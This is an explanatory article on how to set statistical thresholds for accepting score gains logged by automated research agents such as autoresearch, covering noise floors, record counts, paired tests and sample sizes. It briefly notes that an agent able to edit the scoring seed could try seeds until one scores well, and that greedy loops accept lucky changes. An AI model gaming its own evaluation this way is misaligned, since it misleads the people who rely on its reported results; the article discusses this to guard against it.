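# Setting thresholds for accepting gains reported by automated research agents

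## What a research agent reports, and why a better score is weak evidence

An automated research agent is a language model that can edit code, run experiments and read their results. A person gives it a working program and a score to improve. The agent then works alone, often overnight, and leaves a log of the changes it tried, the score each one got and which ones it kept. Someone then has to decide how much of the log to believe. An acceptance threshold is a rule, set before anyone has seen the result, for what evidence is enough to keep a change.

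Such rules matter because a score can easily improve by chance. Training the same program twice usually produces slightly different scores, so among hundreds of attempted changes, some will look like improvements for this reason alone. The system that made these agents popular is a convenient case for estimating how many.

### The autoresearch loop

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy published a small program called autoresearch, which has three important files. The first prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent may not change it. The second contains the human's instructions in plain language. The third is the training file, about 630 lines of Python that define and train a small language model. The agent may change anything in this file.

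In each cycle, the agent edits the training file, for instance by changing the learning rate or the shape of the network. It then trains the model for exactly five minutes of clock time, whatever the edit was, and reads the validation loss, which measures how well the model predicts text it did not train on. The loss is given in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of that text, so lower is better. If the loss is the lowest so far, the agent saves the edited file and starts the next cycle from it. Otherwise it restores the old file. Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reproduces the launch post, in which Karpathy says the agent "accumulates git commits to the training script" as it finds better settings.

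The candidate is the changed program that the agent proposes to keep, and the incumbent is the current best version, which the candidate has to beat. The validation text is the development set, the data on which the agent scores candidates during the search. In *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), autoresearch started from an unedited program that scored 0.998 bits per byte on an H100, a data-center graphics processor, and needed 65 experiments to lower the score to about 0.978. The whole campaign therefore improved the score by about 0.02 bits per byte, and the typical single change improved it by much less.

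Karpathy let the agent work for about two days on nanochat, his small language model project. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 helpful changes, which also made a larger model train 11% faster. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) gives the times behind that figure. The agent searched on a 12-layer model, and its changes cut the time a 24-layer model needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy says a second round cut it to 1.65 hours.

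Critics replied that this was mostly AutoML, the older practice of letting a program search for good model designs and settings. Karpathy answered that an agent that writes arbitrary code and learns from its earlier experiments is far more powerful. The dispute makes little difference to which results to believe, because the scores are equally noisy however the changes are generated.

The rule for keeping changes matters more. Under the greedy rule, the agent keeps any change whose measured score beats the incumbent's, however small the improvement. Autoresearch works this way, as do many later systems. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical prediction tasks, instructs the agent to keep a change only if it beats the best validation score so far, by any margin, and otherwise to "revert it exactly".

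### Noise in a small example

Training a neural network involves chance, because the weights usually start from random values and the training data arrive in a shuffled order. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and a different seed gives different ones. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares rerunning one recipe under several seeds to measuring the same object twice, which tells you how precise the ruler is before you claim that two objects differ in length. Keeping the same seed when the code changes does not remove chance from the comparison, because most edits change the course of training, and the new result also depends partly on luck.

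In an invented example, four runs of one program under four seeds score 0.9956, 0.9975, 0.9985 and 1.0004. Their average is 0.9980, and their standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a single score from the average, is 0.0020. The standard deviation across reruns of the same code is called the noise floor, written σ. The average of several runs varies less than a single score does. Its typical variation, the standard error, is σ divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 0.0020/√4 = 0.0010. *Extremes and Records* (Sabhapandit, 2019) derives this square-root law for independent draws, and it means that halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

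Suppose the agent makes an edit that does nothing, and we compare one run of the candidate with one run of the incumbent. The candidate wins half the time. Keeping a change that brings no true improvement is a false acceptance. Now suppose another edit truly lowers the loss by 0.001. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.0020, or about 0.0028, nearly three times the gain. If the scores follow a bell curve, the better program will score worse in about 36% of such comparisons. Rejecting it in those cases is a missed gain.

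### Six improvements from nothing

In a real loop, the agent compares each new candidate with the best score so far instead of rerunning the incumbent each time, so each lucky run makes the next false acceptance harder. Counting the lucky runs is a solved problem in the theory of records. *Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012) reviews this theory, which researchers have applied to record temperatures and athletics.

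Assume that no change has any effect and that each score is an independent draw from one and the same distribution. After the baseline run and *n* tries there are *n* + 1 scores. Each of them is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest one is the best is 1/(*n* + 1). The first try sets a new record with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/3, and the 700th with probability 1/701. The expected number of records is the sum:

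1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1

An agent following the greedy rule would thus log about six improvements in 700 experiments without improving anything. (Wergen counts the baseline as the first record, which makes the total 7.1.) The variance formula in *Extreme value and record statistics in heavy-tailed processes with long-range memory* (2011) gives a standard deviation of 2.3 across runs, so most such runs would log between four and eight improvements.

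| Tries after the baseline | Expected false improvements | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 700 | 6.1 | 2.3 |
| 7,000 | 8.4 | 2.8 |

This calculation doesn't depend on the noise floor or the shape of the distribution. A team that halves its noise will log just as many false improvements, each about half the size. The count also grows slowly with the number of tries. Two thirds of the records expected in 700 tries fall in the first 100.

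In *How I Built Eval Tools for Karpathy's Autoresearch*, the developer Dean Sharon describes what looks like a very similar case. He writes that after 700 experiments he had six "improvements" and no confidence in any of them. The agreement with 6.1 is only suggestive. Sharon was presenting his own tools for filtering such results, and the six could just as well include two or three real gains, because the model's assumptions never hold exactly.

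The formula's least realistic assumption is that edits are neutral. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, let language models rewrite their own instructions and checked every rewrite on 600 extra questions. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of proposals, depending on the setting, improved on the incumbent. Harmful edits seldom produce a new best score, so in a loop like theirs noise alone should produce fewer new bests than the formula gives. Edits that make the score more erratic have the opposite effect, because a wider spread produces more extreme values. The draws are also not quite independent, because every candidate is scored on the same development set and shares most of its code with the incumbent. Rounding matters a little too, because it can create ties, which the formula assumes never happen and the greedy rule does not count as improvements.

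Real progress also changes the timing of records. Wergen describes a model in which the average score improves by a fixed amount with each try. The chance of a record then settles at a constant level instead of falling as 1/(*n* + 1). Improvements that are as frequent in the sixth hundred tries as in the first are therefore hard to attribute to luck. But if an agent runs out of good ideas, its records will become rarer, much as they would from noise alone.

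Karpathy's run does well by this standard. If no edit had any effect, the chance of 20 or more records in 700 tries would be below one in 100,000. Some of the changes almost certainly worked, and the faster training of the larger model also supports this. But that evidence applies to the 20 changes as a group. The 11% speed-up could have come from twelve of them, with the other eight accepted by luck, and the scores in the log are not enough to identify which changes worked.

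Gao and colleagues also started autoresearch from a program that their own agents had already improved over 50 experiments, and it accepted none of 100 further changes. If the changes were neutral and the baseline ordinary, the chance of that would be only 1 in 101. They attribute the failure to an agent that kept adjusting settings already close to their best values. A lucky baseline score may be a second cause. A program selected over many experiments probably scored well partly by luck, and a small true gain will often fail to beat a lucky score. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. If it occurs, the greedy rule accepts false gains early in a search and misses true ones later.

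### Four ways a gain can mislead

Random variation is the simplest reason a better score can mislead, since one run may happen to come out well. The size of this variation depends heavily on the setup. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.038 bits per byte for one recipe in a version of autoresearch for Apple computers, almost twice the total improvement from 65 experiments on the H100. The Mac mini completed only 20 training steps in its five minutes, so this figure does not apply to Karpathy's runs. The remedy is more runs. The agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), which works on spacecraft control problems, has to repeat its best result with new seeds, and the average of the repeats becomes the headline number instead of the best single score.

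Selecting among many tries turns this luck into a bias. A single noisy comparison can err in either direction, but an agent that keeps the best of several hundred scores selects for errors in its favor. When Hu and Tang's greedy loops had only 16 questions to select on, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above accuracy on a holdout, which is data the agent never scores against during the search. After a false acceptance, every later candidate builds on the wrong program and the agent judges it against a corrupted baseline, which Gao and colleagues call "champion pollution."

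Statistical thresholds can deal with both problems. Repeated runs reduce the random variation. A larger required margin can allow for the number of tries, as can a confirmation run, in which the chosen candidate is run again with fresh seeds. But all of these methods depend on the score measuring the right thing, so they can't detect a gain that comes from a faulty measurement. *AutoResearch* (2026), which describes a different system with nearly the same name, gives a small example. Its agent was timing a matrix multiplication, and the first trial met the speed and accuracy targets but failed a stability check, its only failure. Diagnosing that failure revealed an error in the timing. A timing error that took the same amount off every run would have passed any test of repeatability, and more repeats would have made the result look more convincing.

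A threshold also can't show whether a real gain will carry over to the setting that matters. A five-minute training run stands in for a longer run on a bigger model, and a change that helps in the first may not help in the second. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) reports that most of the changes it examined to the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, did not keep their benefit in models of one to three billion parameters. When tested on a model twice as deep, Karpathy's changes still sped it up, which is better evidence for them than any score from the search itself.

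The Mac experiments show that a statistically strong gain may not be useful. Halving the model's depth setting, which also made the network narrower, improved the score by about nine times the noise floor. This is probably partly because a smaller model gets through more training steps in five minutes. Running a hundred more seeds would very probably confirm the gain, but it wouldn't show whether the smaller model would still score better after a day of training.

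## Measuring the noise before judging any gain

An improvement of 0.001 bits per byte is strong evidence of a real gain if the noise floor σ is 0.0002, but very weak evidence if σ is 0.002. Setting an acceptance threshold therefore requires measuring σ first, by rerunning unchanged code. σ is easy to calculate from the reruns, but it is harder to know which sources of randomness they capture, and a handful of reruns gives only a rough estimate.

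### What differs between two runs

A new seed changes the starting weights, the order of the data and, in some programs, dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the seed changed the starting values of the weights that fine-tuning added and the order of the data. The training text, settings and benchmark stayed the same, and the model always gave its most probable answer, so all the spread in scores came from training. That spread was about twice as large as the error bar that papers usually quote.

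The usual error bar measures a different source of noise, the choice of test questions. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 60% of 500 questions, this is √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or 2.2 percentage points. Rerunning with new seeds doesn't reduce this error, because every run uses the same questions, so a test set that happens to suit the candidate will suit it in every rerun.

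Hardware can add variation even when the seed is fixed. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order in which a graphics processor adds them slightly affects the sum, and this order can change between runs. Runs can still match exactly. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Giles Thomas retrained a small language model with the same seed on a different rented machine more than a month later and got a bit-for-bit identical model.

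Timing scores rarely repeat so exactly. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up existing programs, judged the same finished submissions twice more and estimated the measurement uncertainty of a single run at about 1.5 points. Ten submissions switched between correct and incorrect, seven of them because a numerical result fell within the tolerance only once. Timing also affects Autoresearch, since a slower machine completes fewer training steps in five minutes.

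If the program under test is a language model or an agent, it usually generates its words partly at random. The training seed doesn't affect this randomness unless the same seed also controls the sampling.

| Source of variation | Does a new training seed change it? | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights, data order, dropout | Yes | Retrain with new seeds |
| Hardware and timing | No, but it can vary by itself | Rerun with the same seed |
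| Choice of test questions | No | √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or new questions |
| Random answers of the model under test | Usually not | Score the same model several times |
| Choice of training data | No, if the seed only shuffles it | Collect fresh data |
| Prompt wording, layout of the compiled code | No | Vary it on purpose |

The conditions in the last row are easy to overlook because they stay the same in every rerun. *How to benchmark* (2026) describes two versions of a data structure that should have been equally fast but differed by perhaps 10%. The cause was the position of the compiled code in memory, which the investigators confirmed by building 16 copies of the program with irrelevant constants added. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial language model services with prompts reworded to keep the same meaning. The typical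 spread from rewording was 11 to 58 times the spread from rerunning. The gain from a new prompt can therefore be many times the σ measured by reruns and still come from one lucky phrasing.

Rerunning finished code also doesn't measure how much the agent's own search varies. Gao and colleagues ran their whole system three times from the same starting program and got best scores of 0.9777, 0.9795 and 0.9780. In *Accelerate Bench*, the scores of independent agent runs had standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points for the two agents tested. That larger spread matters for choosing between agents, but deciding whether to keep a particular change requires the σ of the code.

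### Two ways to estimate σ

Jain and Linares, in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, measure σ on the unedited baseline. They run it with *K* different seeds and average the scores. They then subtract the average from each score, square the differences, add them up, divide by *K* − 1 and take the square root:

σ = √( Σ(score − average)² / (*K* − 1) )

The four invented scores from the first section, 0.9956, 0.9975, 0.9985 and 1.0004, differ from their average by 0.0024, 0.0005, 0.0005 and 0.0024. The squares of these differences add up to 0.00001202. Dividing by *K* − 1, which is 3, gives 0.00000401, and the square root of that is 0.0020. Dividing by *K* instead would give 0.0017, which is too low on average because scores lie closer to their own average than to the true one.

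Gao and colleagues set no runs aside for this purpose. When a candidate's gain is too small to trust, their system reruns it with a second seed anyway, and this leaves two scores for the same code. If *d* is the difference between the two scores and there are *n* such pairs, then:

σ = √( Σ*d*² / 2*n* )

The formula divides by 2 because the difference between two independent scores has twice the variance of a single score. Suppose three pairs differ by 0.0010, 0.0006 and 0.0014. The squares add up to 0.00000332. Dividing by 6, twice the number of pairs, gives 0.00000055, and the square root is 0.0007. The system uses a cautious default until it has three pairs, then applies the formula. It locks σ once it has five pairs, so that later pairs can't overturn earlier decisions.

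The baseline method takes *K* runs before the search starts. For autoresearch, ten runs take 50 minutes, about a tenth of a night. The pairs need no extra runs, but they become available only when candidates fall into the doubtful range, so they can't inform the earliest decisions. They also give less information per run. Five pairs take ten runs but are only as precise as six seeds of one program, because each pair uses one run to estimate its own average.

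A more serious weakness is that the pairs are not a random sample, because the system reruns a candidate only if its first score was slightly better than the incumbent's. Suppose that no change has any effect, that scores follow a bell curve and that the doubtful range is 2σ wide. If the incumbent's recorded score equals its true average, the formula gives a σ about 6% too low. But if the recorded score was 2σ better than that average by luck, every first score in the range is also at least 2σ better than average, and the second scores are usually much worse. The formula then gives a σ about 83% too high. Running the candidate twice more and pairing only the two new scores would remove this bias, but it requires one extra run.

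Both methods also assume that σ is the same for all programs. A σ measured on the baseline may be a poor estimate for programs the agent reaches later. The pairs come from the current region of the search, but they mix several candidates.

### How far off the estimate can be

If scores are normally distributed and *s* is the estimate of σ, then (*K* − 1)*s*²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with *K* − 1 degrees of freedom. The 2.5% and 97.5% points of this distribution give an exact 95% interval for the true σ. For *n* unselected pairs, *n* replaces *K* − 1.

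The last column of the table applies the interval to the rule of keeping a change if one run beats the incumbent's average by 2σ. If σ and the average were known exactly, a useless change would pass 2.3% of the time.

| Design | Runs | True σ, as a multiple of the estimate | Useless changes that pass a "2σ" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pairs | 6 | 0.57 to 3.73 | 0.02% to 30% |
| 5 seeds | 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 0.04% to 24% |
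| 5 pairs | 10 | 0.62 to 2.45 | 0.07% to 21% |
| 10 seeds | 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 0.2% to 14% |
| 20 seeds | 20 | 0.76 to 1.46 | 0.4% to 9% |

A "two sigma" threshold estimated from five seeds could be anywhere from 0.7 to 3.3 times the true σ. At 0.7σ it accepts a quarter of the useless changes, and at 3.3σ it rejects most of the small real gains. The error doesn't average out over a campaign, because every decision uses the same wrong σ.

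Averaged over all the estimates of σ a team might get, the 2σ rule passes 5.8% of useless changes with five seeds, 3.8% with ten and 3.0% with twenty. Student's t distribution allows for σ being estimated, and using it to set the threshold brings the average back to 2.3%. The threshold becomes about 2.9 times the estimated σ for five seeds, 2.3 times for ten and 2.1 times for twenty. A team with an unlucky estimate will still have a bad threshold, and only more runs make that less likely.

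Jain and Linares met this problem in their spacecraft docking task when they undid the agent's edits one at a time to see which ones mattered. The learning rate seemed to matter when they estimated σ from a small sample, but not after they measured σ again over ten seeds. Their main results are much less likely to be noise. The docking gain was 5.2 times the estimated σ, and would still be 2.8 times the true σ if that were at the top of the ten-seed interval.

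### When a change alters the noise

An agent's edits can change σ as well as the average. Jain and Linares ran both the baseline and the winning program with ten seeds. In their rendezvous task, where the score is how far the spacecraft misses its target, the standard deviation was 0.26 m for the baseline and 0.007 m for the winner. In the docking task, it fell from 1.55 to 0.07.

The baseline's σ was good enough to show that the winner beat the baseline, but it would be useless for comparing two good programs. When Jain and Linares undid four minor edits of the rendezvous winner together, the miss distance rose from 0.101 to 0.192 m. This increase is only a third of the baseline's σ, but 13 times the winner's.

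Noise can differ just as much between two leading candidates. The best single docking score, 0.33, came from a network 128 units wide. Over ten new seeds, this network averaged 0.61 with a standard deviation of 0.24, while one twice as wide averaged 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.07. A threshold based on the wider network's standard deviation would be far too lenient for the narrower one. *Who Moved the Frontier?*, which designs payments for shared searches of this kind, has to assume an upper limit on every run's noise. Its guarantee fails if a candidate is noisier than that limit, or if the person who submits it controls the randomness. The same problem arises if an agent can edit the seed, since it could try seeds until one scores well. The scoring seeds therefore belong in a file that the agent can't change.

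Many teams have the resources to repeat only the baseline. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) ran eight baseline setups three times each and 15 modified ones once each, then judged the modified ones by the baseline noise. This assumes that the modifications don't change the noise. The paper compared the noise with and without its modifications, and also checked that its verdicts would hold if the assumption were false. The second check is probably more valuable, because comparing two standard deviations takes many runs. With three runs on each side, a test at the 5% level detects a difference only if one standard deviation is more than six times the other, while with ten on each side, a factor of two is enough.

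Rerunning the new incumbent is therefore worthwhile after any edit that could plausibly affect its stability, such as a change in batch size, learning rate, model size or training length. A change of hardware or test set also requires a new estimate of σ.

### How much noise experimenters have found

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the noise in coding agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with solutions graded by automated tests. The study ran twelve combinations of model, agent software and sampling temperature ten times each, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Across the ten runs of each combination, the standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 percentage points, and the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A reported gain of two or three points from a single run could therefore easily be luck.

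Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. At zero, the model should always pick the most probable word, but the noise remained. In one case, two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) and then phrased the next step slightly differently. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem. For one model, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points at temperature zero, although with ten runs at each setting this increase could be chance.

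These reruns also show how σ differs from the error of a finite test set. One agent solved 31.4% of the problems on average, for which the formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points, but its ten runs had a standard deviation of only 1.0 point. An agent solves some problems every time and others never, and neither kind adds to the spread between reruns. The smaller figure is right for judging whether a change helps on these 500 problems, but too small for a claim about coding problems in general.

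*SERA* (Shen, Tormoen et al., 2026) trained coding agents under 78 conditions, with three seeds each, and scored them on the same benchmark. The standard deviations across seeds ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 points, with a median of 1.2. The paper divides the difference between two methods by the typical standard deviation to get a signal-to-noise ratio. It treats noise as dominant if the ratio is below 1, the result as borderline and in need of more seeds if it is between 1 and 2, and the effect as probably real if it is above 2. Its 4.7-point lead over an older method of making training data had a ratio of 4.4, while its claim that the trained model had matched its larger teacher model had a ratio of only 1.4.

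The bands are useful, but the ratio ignores the number of runs. A ratio of 2 is 1.4 standard errors if each method ran once, and 2.4 if each ran three times. Three seeds also give a poor estimate of σ for any one condition. One of the 78 conditions scored exactly 44.0% on all three seeds, which would make σ zero and the ratio infinite. If every condition had a true σ of about 1.4 points, nine in ten of the three-seed estimates would fall between 0.3 and 2.5. Much of the apparent variation in noise may therefore come from small samples, and a σ pooled over similar conditions is safer than a separate one for each.

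The winner can also vary across three seeds. When Shen and colleagues compared ways of shortening long training examples, keeping about 95% of each example scored best on two seeds. On the third, keeping 92% scored best, and the 95% version scored 2.2 points lower.

Some tasks are far noisier than this. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, retrained an agent that operates websites by looking at screenshots. In the least stable task, the agent had to click a filter that it normally ignored. Across five training seeds, it did so in 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the test situations. An earlier draft had reported 0 out of 14 and concluded that training could not fix the problem, but they withdrew that claim.

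They also traced the sources of the noise by collecting three separate batches of training data and training with eight seeds on each. In the filter task, the choice of batch accounted for 48% of the variance and the seed for about 10%. Most of the rest was variation between runs that neither explained. Scoring the same model again always gave the same result. Changing only the seed would therefore have missed the largest source of noise. Drawing the batches as subsets of one collection, which takes fewer resources, halved the measured σ from 0.36 to 0.18. It also hid the complete failures, which occurred in 3 of 10 runs with separate batches and in none of 24 with subsets.

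The results of this task seem to form two clusters, one near 9% and the other near 80%. The evidence for two clusters is modest (p = 0.07 with ten runs). If they are real, almost no run scores near the 53% average, and thresholds that assume a bell curve will be misleading. Reporting how often training fails outright would then be better.

Sahu and Pandey also estimated how often, with this much noise, a comparison of single runs would make a true gain look like a loss. This would happen 33 to 44% of the time for a gain of 7.7 points, the size of one published result, and 25 to 34% of the time even for a gain of 20 points. These estimates assume the noise of the noisiest task in their own study. With a σ of 1.5 points, typical of the coding agents above, a 7.7-point gain would almost never look like a loss.

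Thomas's experiment is closer to what an autoresearch agent does. He tried a series of changes to a model with 163 million parameters, one run each, and most of them lowered the loss. He then trained the baseline with two more seeds. The original baseline had a loss of 3.692, and the new seeds gave 3.673 and 3.654, so changing the seed alone lowered the loss by up to 0.038.

| Change | Test loss | Gain over the original baseline run | Gain over the average of three baseline runs |
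|---|---|---|---|
| Full 32-bit precision | 3.679 | 0.013 | −0.006 |
| Gradient clipping | 3.678 | 0.014 | −0.005 |
| Bias in the attention layers | 3.669 | 0.023 | 0.004 |
| GPT-2's weight decay | 3.643 | 0.049 | 0.030 |
| No dropout | 3.641 | 0.051 | 0.032 |
| Learning rate schedule | 3.602 | 0.090 | 0.071 |

The three baseline losses have a standard deviation (σ) of 0.019. Of the six reported improvements, only the learning rate schedule beats the baseline average by more than 3σ, and two don't beat it at all.

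Thomas then separated the effect of the starting weights from that of the randomness during training by holding one fixed and varying the other over three runs. He concluded that the starting weights cause most of the noise. He reported standard deviations of 0.012 and 0.009 for these two tests, but calculated them without dividing by the number of runs. With the *K* − 1 formula, his losses give 0.0085 for the starting weights and 0.0061 for the rest of training. With three runs per test, that difference is much too small to support his conclusion.

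### Comparing on the same questions and seeds

Thomas believed that most of his changes had started from the same weights as the baseline, so he compared them again using only the noise that arises during training. By this narrower standard, the lower weight decay and the removal of dropout also beat the noise. This is a paired comparison, in which both versions share as many sources of chance as possible and the shared luck cancels. If both have the same σ and their scores have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the difference is:

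σ√(2(1 − ρ))

Without any correlation this is 1.41σ. At a correlation of 0.5 it falls to σ, and at 0.9 to 0.45σ.

The easiest way to pair two versions is to score both on the same test questions and compare their answers question by question. Suppose the incumbent gets 300 of 500 questions right and the candidate gets 310. If they had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of this two-point difference would be 3.1 points. On a shared set, most questions cancel because both versions get them right or both get them wrong. If the candidate wins 20 questions that the incumbent loses, and loses 10 that the incumbent wins, only those 30 affect the difference. The standard error falls to 1.1 points, so the two-point gain is 1.8 standard errors instead of 0.6. Comparing individual questions also shows instability that can't be seen in the totals, because a version that gains ten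 correct answers and loses ten others has the same total as before. Chen and colleagues could see the large effect of rewording only in a matched analysis of this kind.

Pairing by training seed is less reliable, because an edit that uses more random numbers early shifts all the later ones. Adding bias terms to Thomas's model changed the starting weights in this way, although the seed was still 42. Even when the weights match, a single pair shows only that the change helps from one starting point, and Thomas's had given an unusually poor baseline.

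Several shared seeds are therefore better than one. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents that find their way through small grid worlds, trained every version with the same 30 seeds and scored them on the same maps. Maps that are hard for everyone then drop out of the comparison. What is left for each seed has the variance:

σ²(seed) + σ²(seed × map)/maps + σ²(evaluation)/(maps × repeats)

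The middle term arises because models trained from different seeds do well on different maps. Repeating the evaluation shrinks only the last term, and adding maps shrinks the last two. Shrinking the first requires more training seeds, so a team that scores the same trained model a hundred times may hardly improve its comparison.

For timing scores, the shared condition is the state of the machine. *BOXBOX* (2026), a system in which agents speed up software and revise their own working rules, added a rule for this after one fast run made a code change look promising. The agent now keeps an unchanged copy of the program and warms up both versions in the same way. It then alternates between them, so that a slowdown partway through affects both, and starts a fresh process for each run. Finally, it compares the medians and the spread.

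To check whether pairing helped, we can take the difference in scores for each of several shared seeds and calculate the standard deviation of these differences. If it is close to 1.41σ, the shared seeds have removed no noise. Like any standard deviation from so few runs, this one is imprecise, and with five shared seeds the interval is again 0.60 to 2.87 times the estimate.

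## Choosing the minimum gain and the number of repeats

Once a team knows σ, it must decide how large a gain to require and how many runs to use to check it. The minimum worthwhile gain is the smallest true improvement that would justify adopting a change. It depends on the money, time and extra code the change requires, not on noise. The number of runs depends on how reliably the team needs to distinguish a gain of that size from noise. The calculations below compare one candidate with one incumbent and ignore the other changes the agent tried.

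### Size and evidence

Suppose σ is 0.0014 and a team wants gains of at least 0.001. If it compares single runs and accepts any measured gain of at least that size, it will accept 31% of useless changes, because the difference between two runs of equally good programs has a standard deviation of 0.0020.

A team that looks only at the evidence has the opposite problem, because any real gain becomes statistically significant with enough runs. Reliably detecting a gain of 0.0001 would take almost 4,000 runs of each version. Nobody would train a model that many times, but it is routine to time a millisecond-long function that often. The program then fills up with changes that are too small to notice but still have to be maintained.

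Putting a price on gains makes the minimum less arbitrary. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, did this for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with two prolific contributors, it estimated that a further 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which it rounds to $2,500. If reviewing and maintaining a change takes eight hours of work, or $1,200, the change should make training at least 0.5% faster, which is 0.4 seconds in an 80-second run.

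METR calls these estimates highly uncertain. The estimates also measure the cost of finding the same gain by hand, which can differ greatly from what the gain is worth. A team that spends $1 million a year on training runs would recover the $1,200 within a year from a 0.12% gain, while a team that has finished training would never recover it. Some real gains are unwelcome for other reasons. METR thought only about 70% of its best agents' contributions were fit to merge by the contest maintainer's standards.

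### The sample-size formula

If we run each version *n* times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). Let α be the chance we allow of accepting a useless change, and let *z*<sub>α</sub> be the number of standard deviations above its mean that a normally distributed variable exceeds with probability α. We accept the change if the measured gain is more than *z*<sub>α</sub>σ√(2/*n*).

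Now suppose that the true gain is δ. The measured gain will vary around δ with the same standard error. To miss the gain with a probability of only β, we need δ to lie *z*<sub>β</sub> standard errors above the cut-off:

δ = (*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>) σ√(2/*n*)

Solving for *n* gives:

*n* = 2(*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)²(σ/δ)²

A common choice is α = 0.01 and β = 0.2, which gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain (the test's power). Whether these rates are sensible depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The *z* values are 2.33 and 0.84, so the formula becomes *n* ≈ 20(σ/δ)². Detecting a true gain equal to σ therefore takes about 20 runs of each version, and detecting a gain half as large takes about 80.

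| True gain, with σ = 0.0014 | Runs of each version, σ known | Runs of each version, σ estimated from these runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0007 | 80 | 82 |
| 0.0014 | 20 | 22 |
| 0.0028 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.0050 | 2 | 4 |

The last column matters most when there are few runs. With two runs of each version and no other information about σ, a gain must reach 6.96 estimated standard errors, based on Student's t distribution, instead of 2.33. A true gain of 0.005 would then pass only about 24% of the time, compared with about 70% for three runs of each version and about 93% for four.

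*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* shows the same penalty in real data. It compared a baseline with the QK-Norm modification, using three seeds for each, and found a difference of 4.39 standard errors. If σ were known, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large in either direction if there is no real effect) would be about one in 90,000. Because each standard deviation was estimated from three runs, the p-value was 0.015. Counting only differences in the expected direction would halve it to about 0.0075. The same data would therefore pass a one-sided 1% rule but fail a two-sided one, so the rule has to specify which it is. One-sided is the natural choice for accepting improvements.

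The δ in the formula should be the minimum worthwhile gain. If that requires more runs than the team can do, the team can solve the formula for δ instead to find the smallest gain that the available runs can reliably detect. With σ = 0.0014, eight runs of each version reliably detect a gain of 0.0022, and three runs of each detect a gain of 0.0036. Smaller gains will sometimes pass the test, but a failed test is little evidence against a smaller gain.

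Reusing the incumbent's runs for every candidate that challenges it reduces the number of new runs needed. With 40 existing runs of the incumbent, a gain of one σ takes about 14 new runs instead of 20, although a lucky incumbent average would then bias every comparison against the candidates. Shared seeds can also reduce the number of runs needed, which is multiplied by 1 − ρ if the two versions' scores have a correlation of ρ.

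A team can also test several small changes together. By the formula, testing five gains of 0.0007 that add up to 0.0035 takes about three runs of each version, while testing any one of them alone takes 80. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a large test of agents on the speedrun, the weaker agents often threw away small gains because no single gain was large enough to meet the threshold. However, gains tested together may not add up, and a harmful change may be accepted along with four good ones.

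### Parameter Golf: a minimum gain inside the test

In spring 2026 OpenAI ran a public contest called Parameter Golf. Participants had ten minutes on eight H100s to train a language model that fit, with its code, in 16 megabytes. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 people in eight weeks. A new record had to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats, and the run logs had to support that margin at p < 0.01.

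The limit applies to the loss per token, measured in nats, a unit of information equal to 1.44 bits. The leaderboard ranked entries in bits per byte, so participants had to convert. For a record submission in April, kevclark (2026), in *Record*, reports an average loss of 2.80428 nats, or 1.08563 bits per byte. At that ratio, 0.005 nats equals about 0.0019 bits per byte. The ratio depends on how the program splits text into tokens. That entry doubled the vocabulary from 4,096 tokens to 8,192, so each token covered more bytes on average and 0.005 nats per token became a smaller improvement per byte. Setting the minimum in bits per byte would have been simpler.

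The five seeds of this entry have a standard deviation of 0.0019 nats, so the required gain was about 2.7σ. How hard the rule is to satisfy depends on the null hypothesis, which is what the test has to rule out. One possible rule requires the measured gain to be at least 0.005 and the test to rule out a true gain of zero. Parameter Golf's wording is stricter because the test has to rule out every true gain below 0.005. The table shows the measured gain needed under each rule if both versions have the same number of runs and a standard deviation of 0.0019.

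| Runs of each version | Gain needed if the test must rule out zero | Gain needed if the test must rule out less than 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0057 | 0.0107 |
| 5 | 0.0050 | 0.0084 |
| 10 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 |

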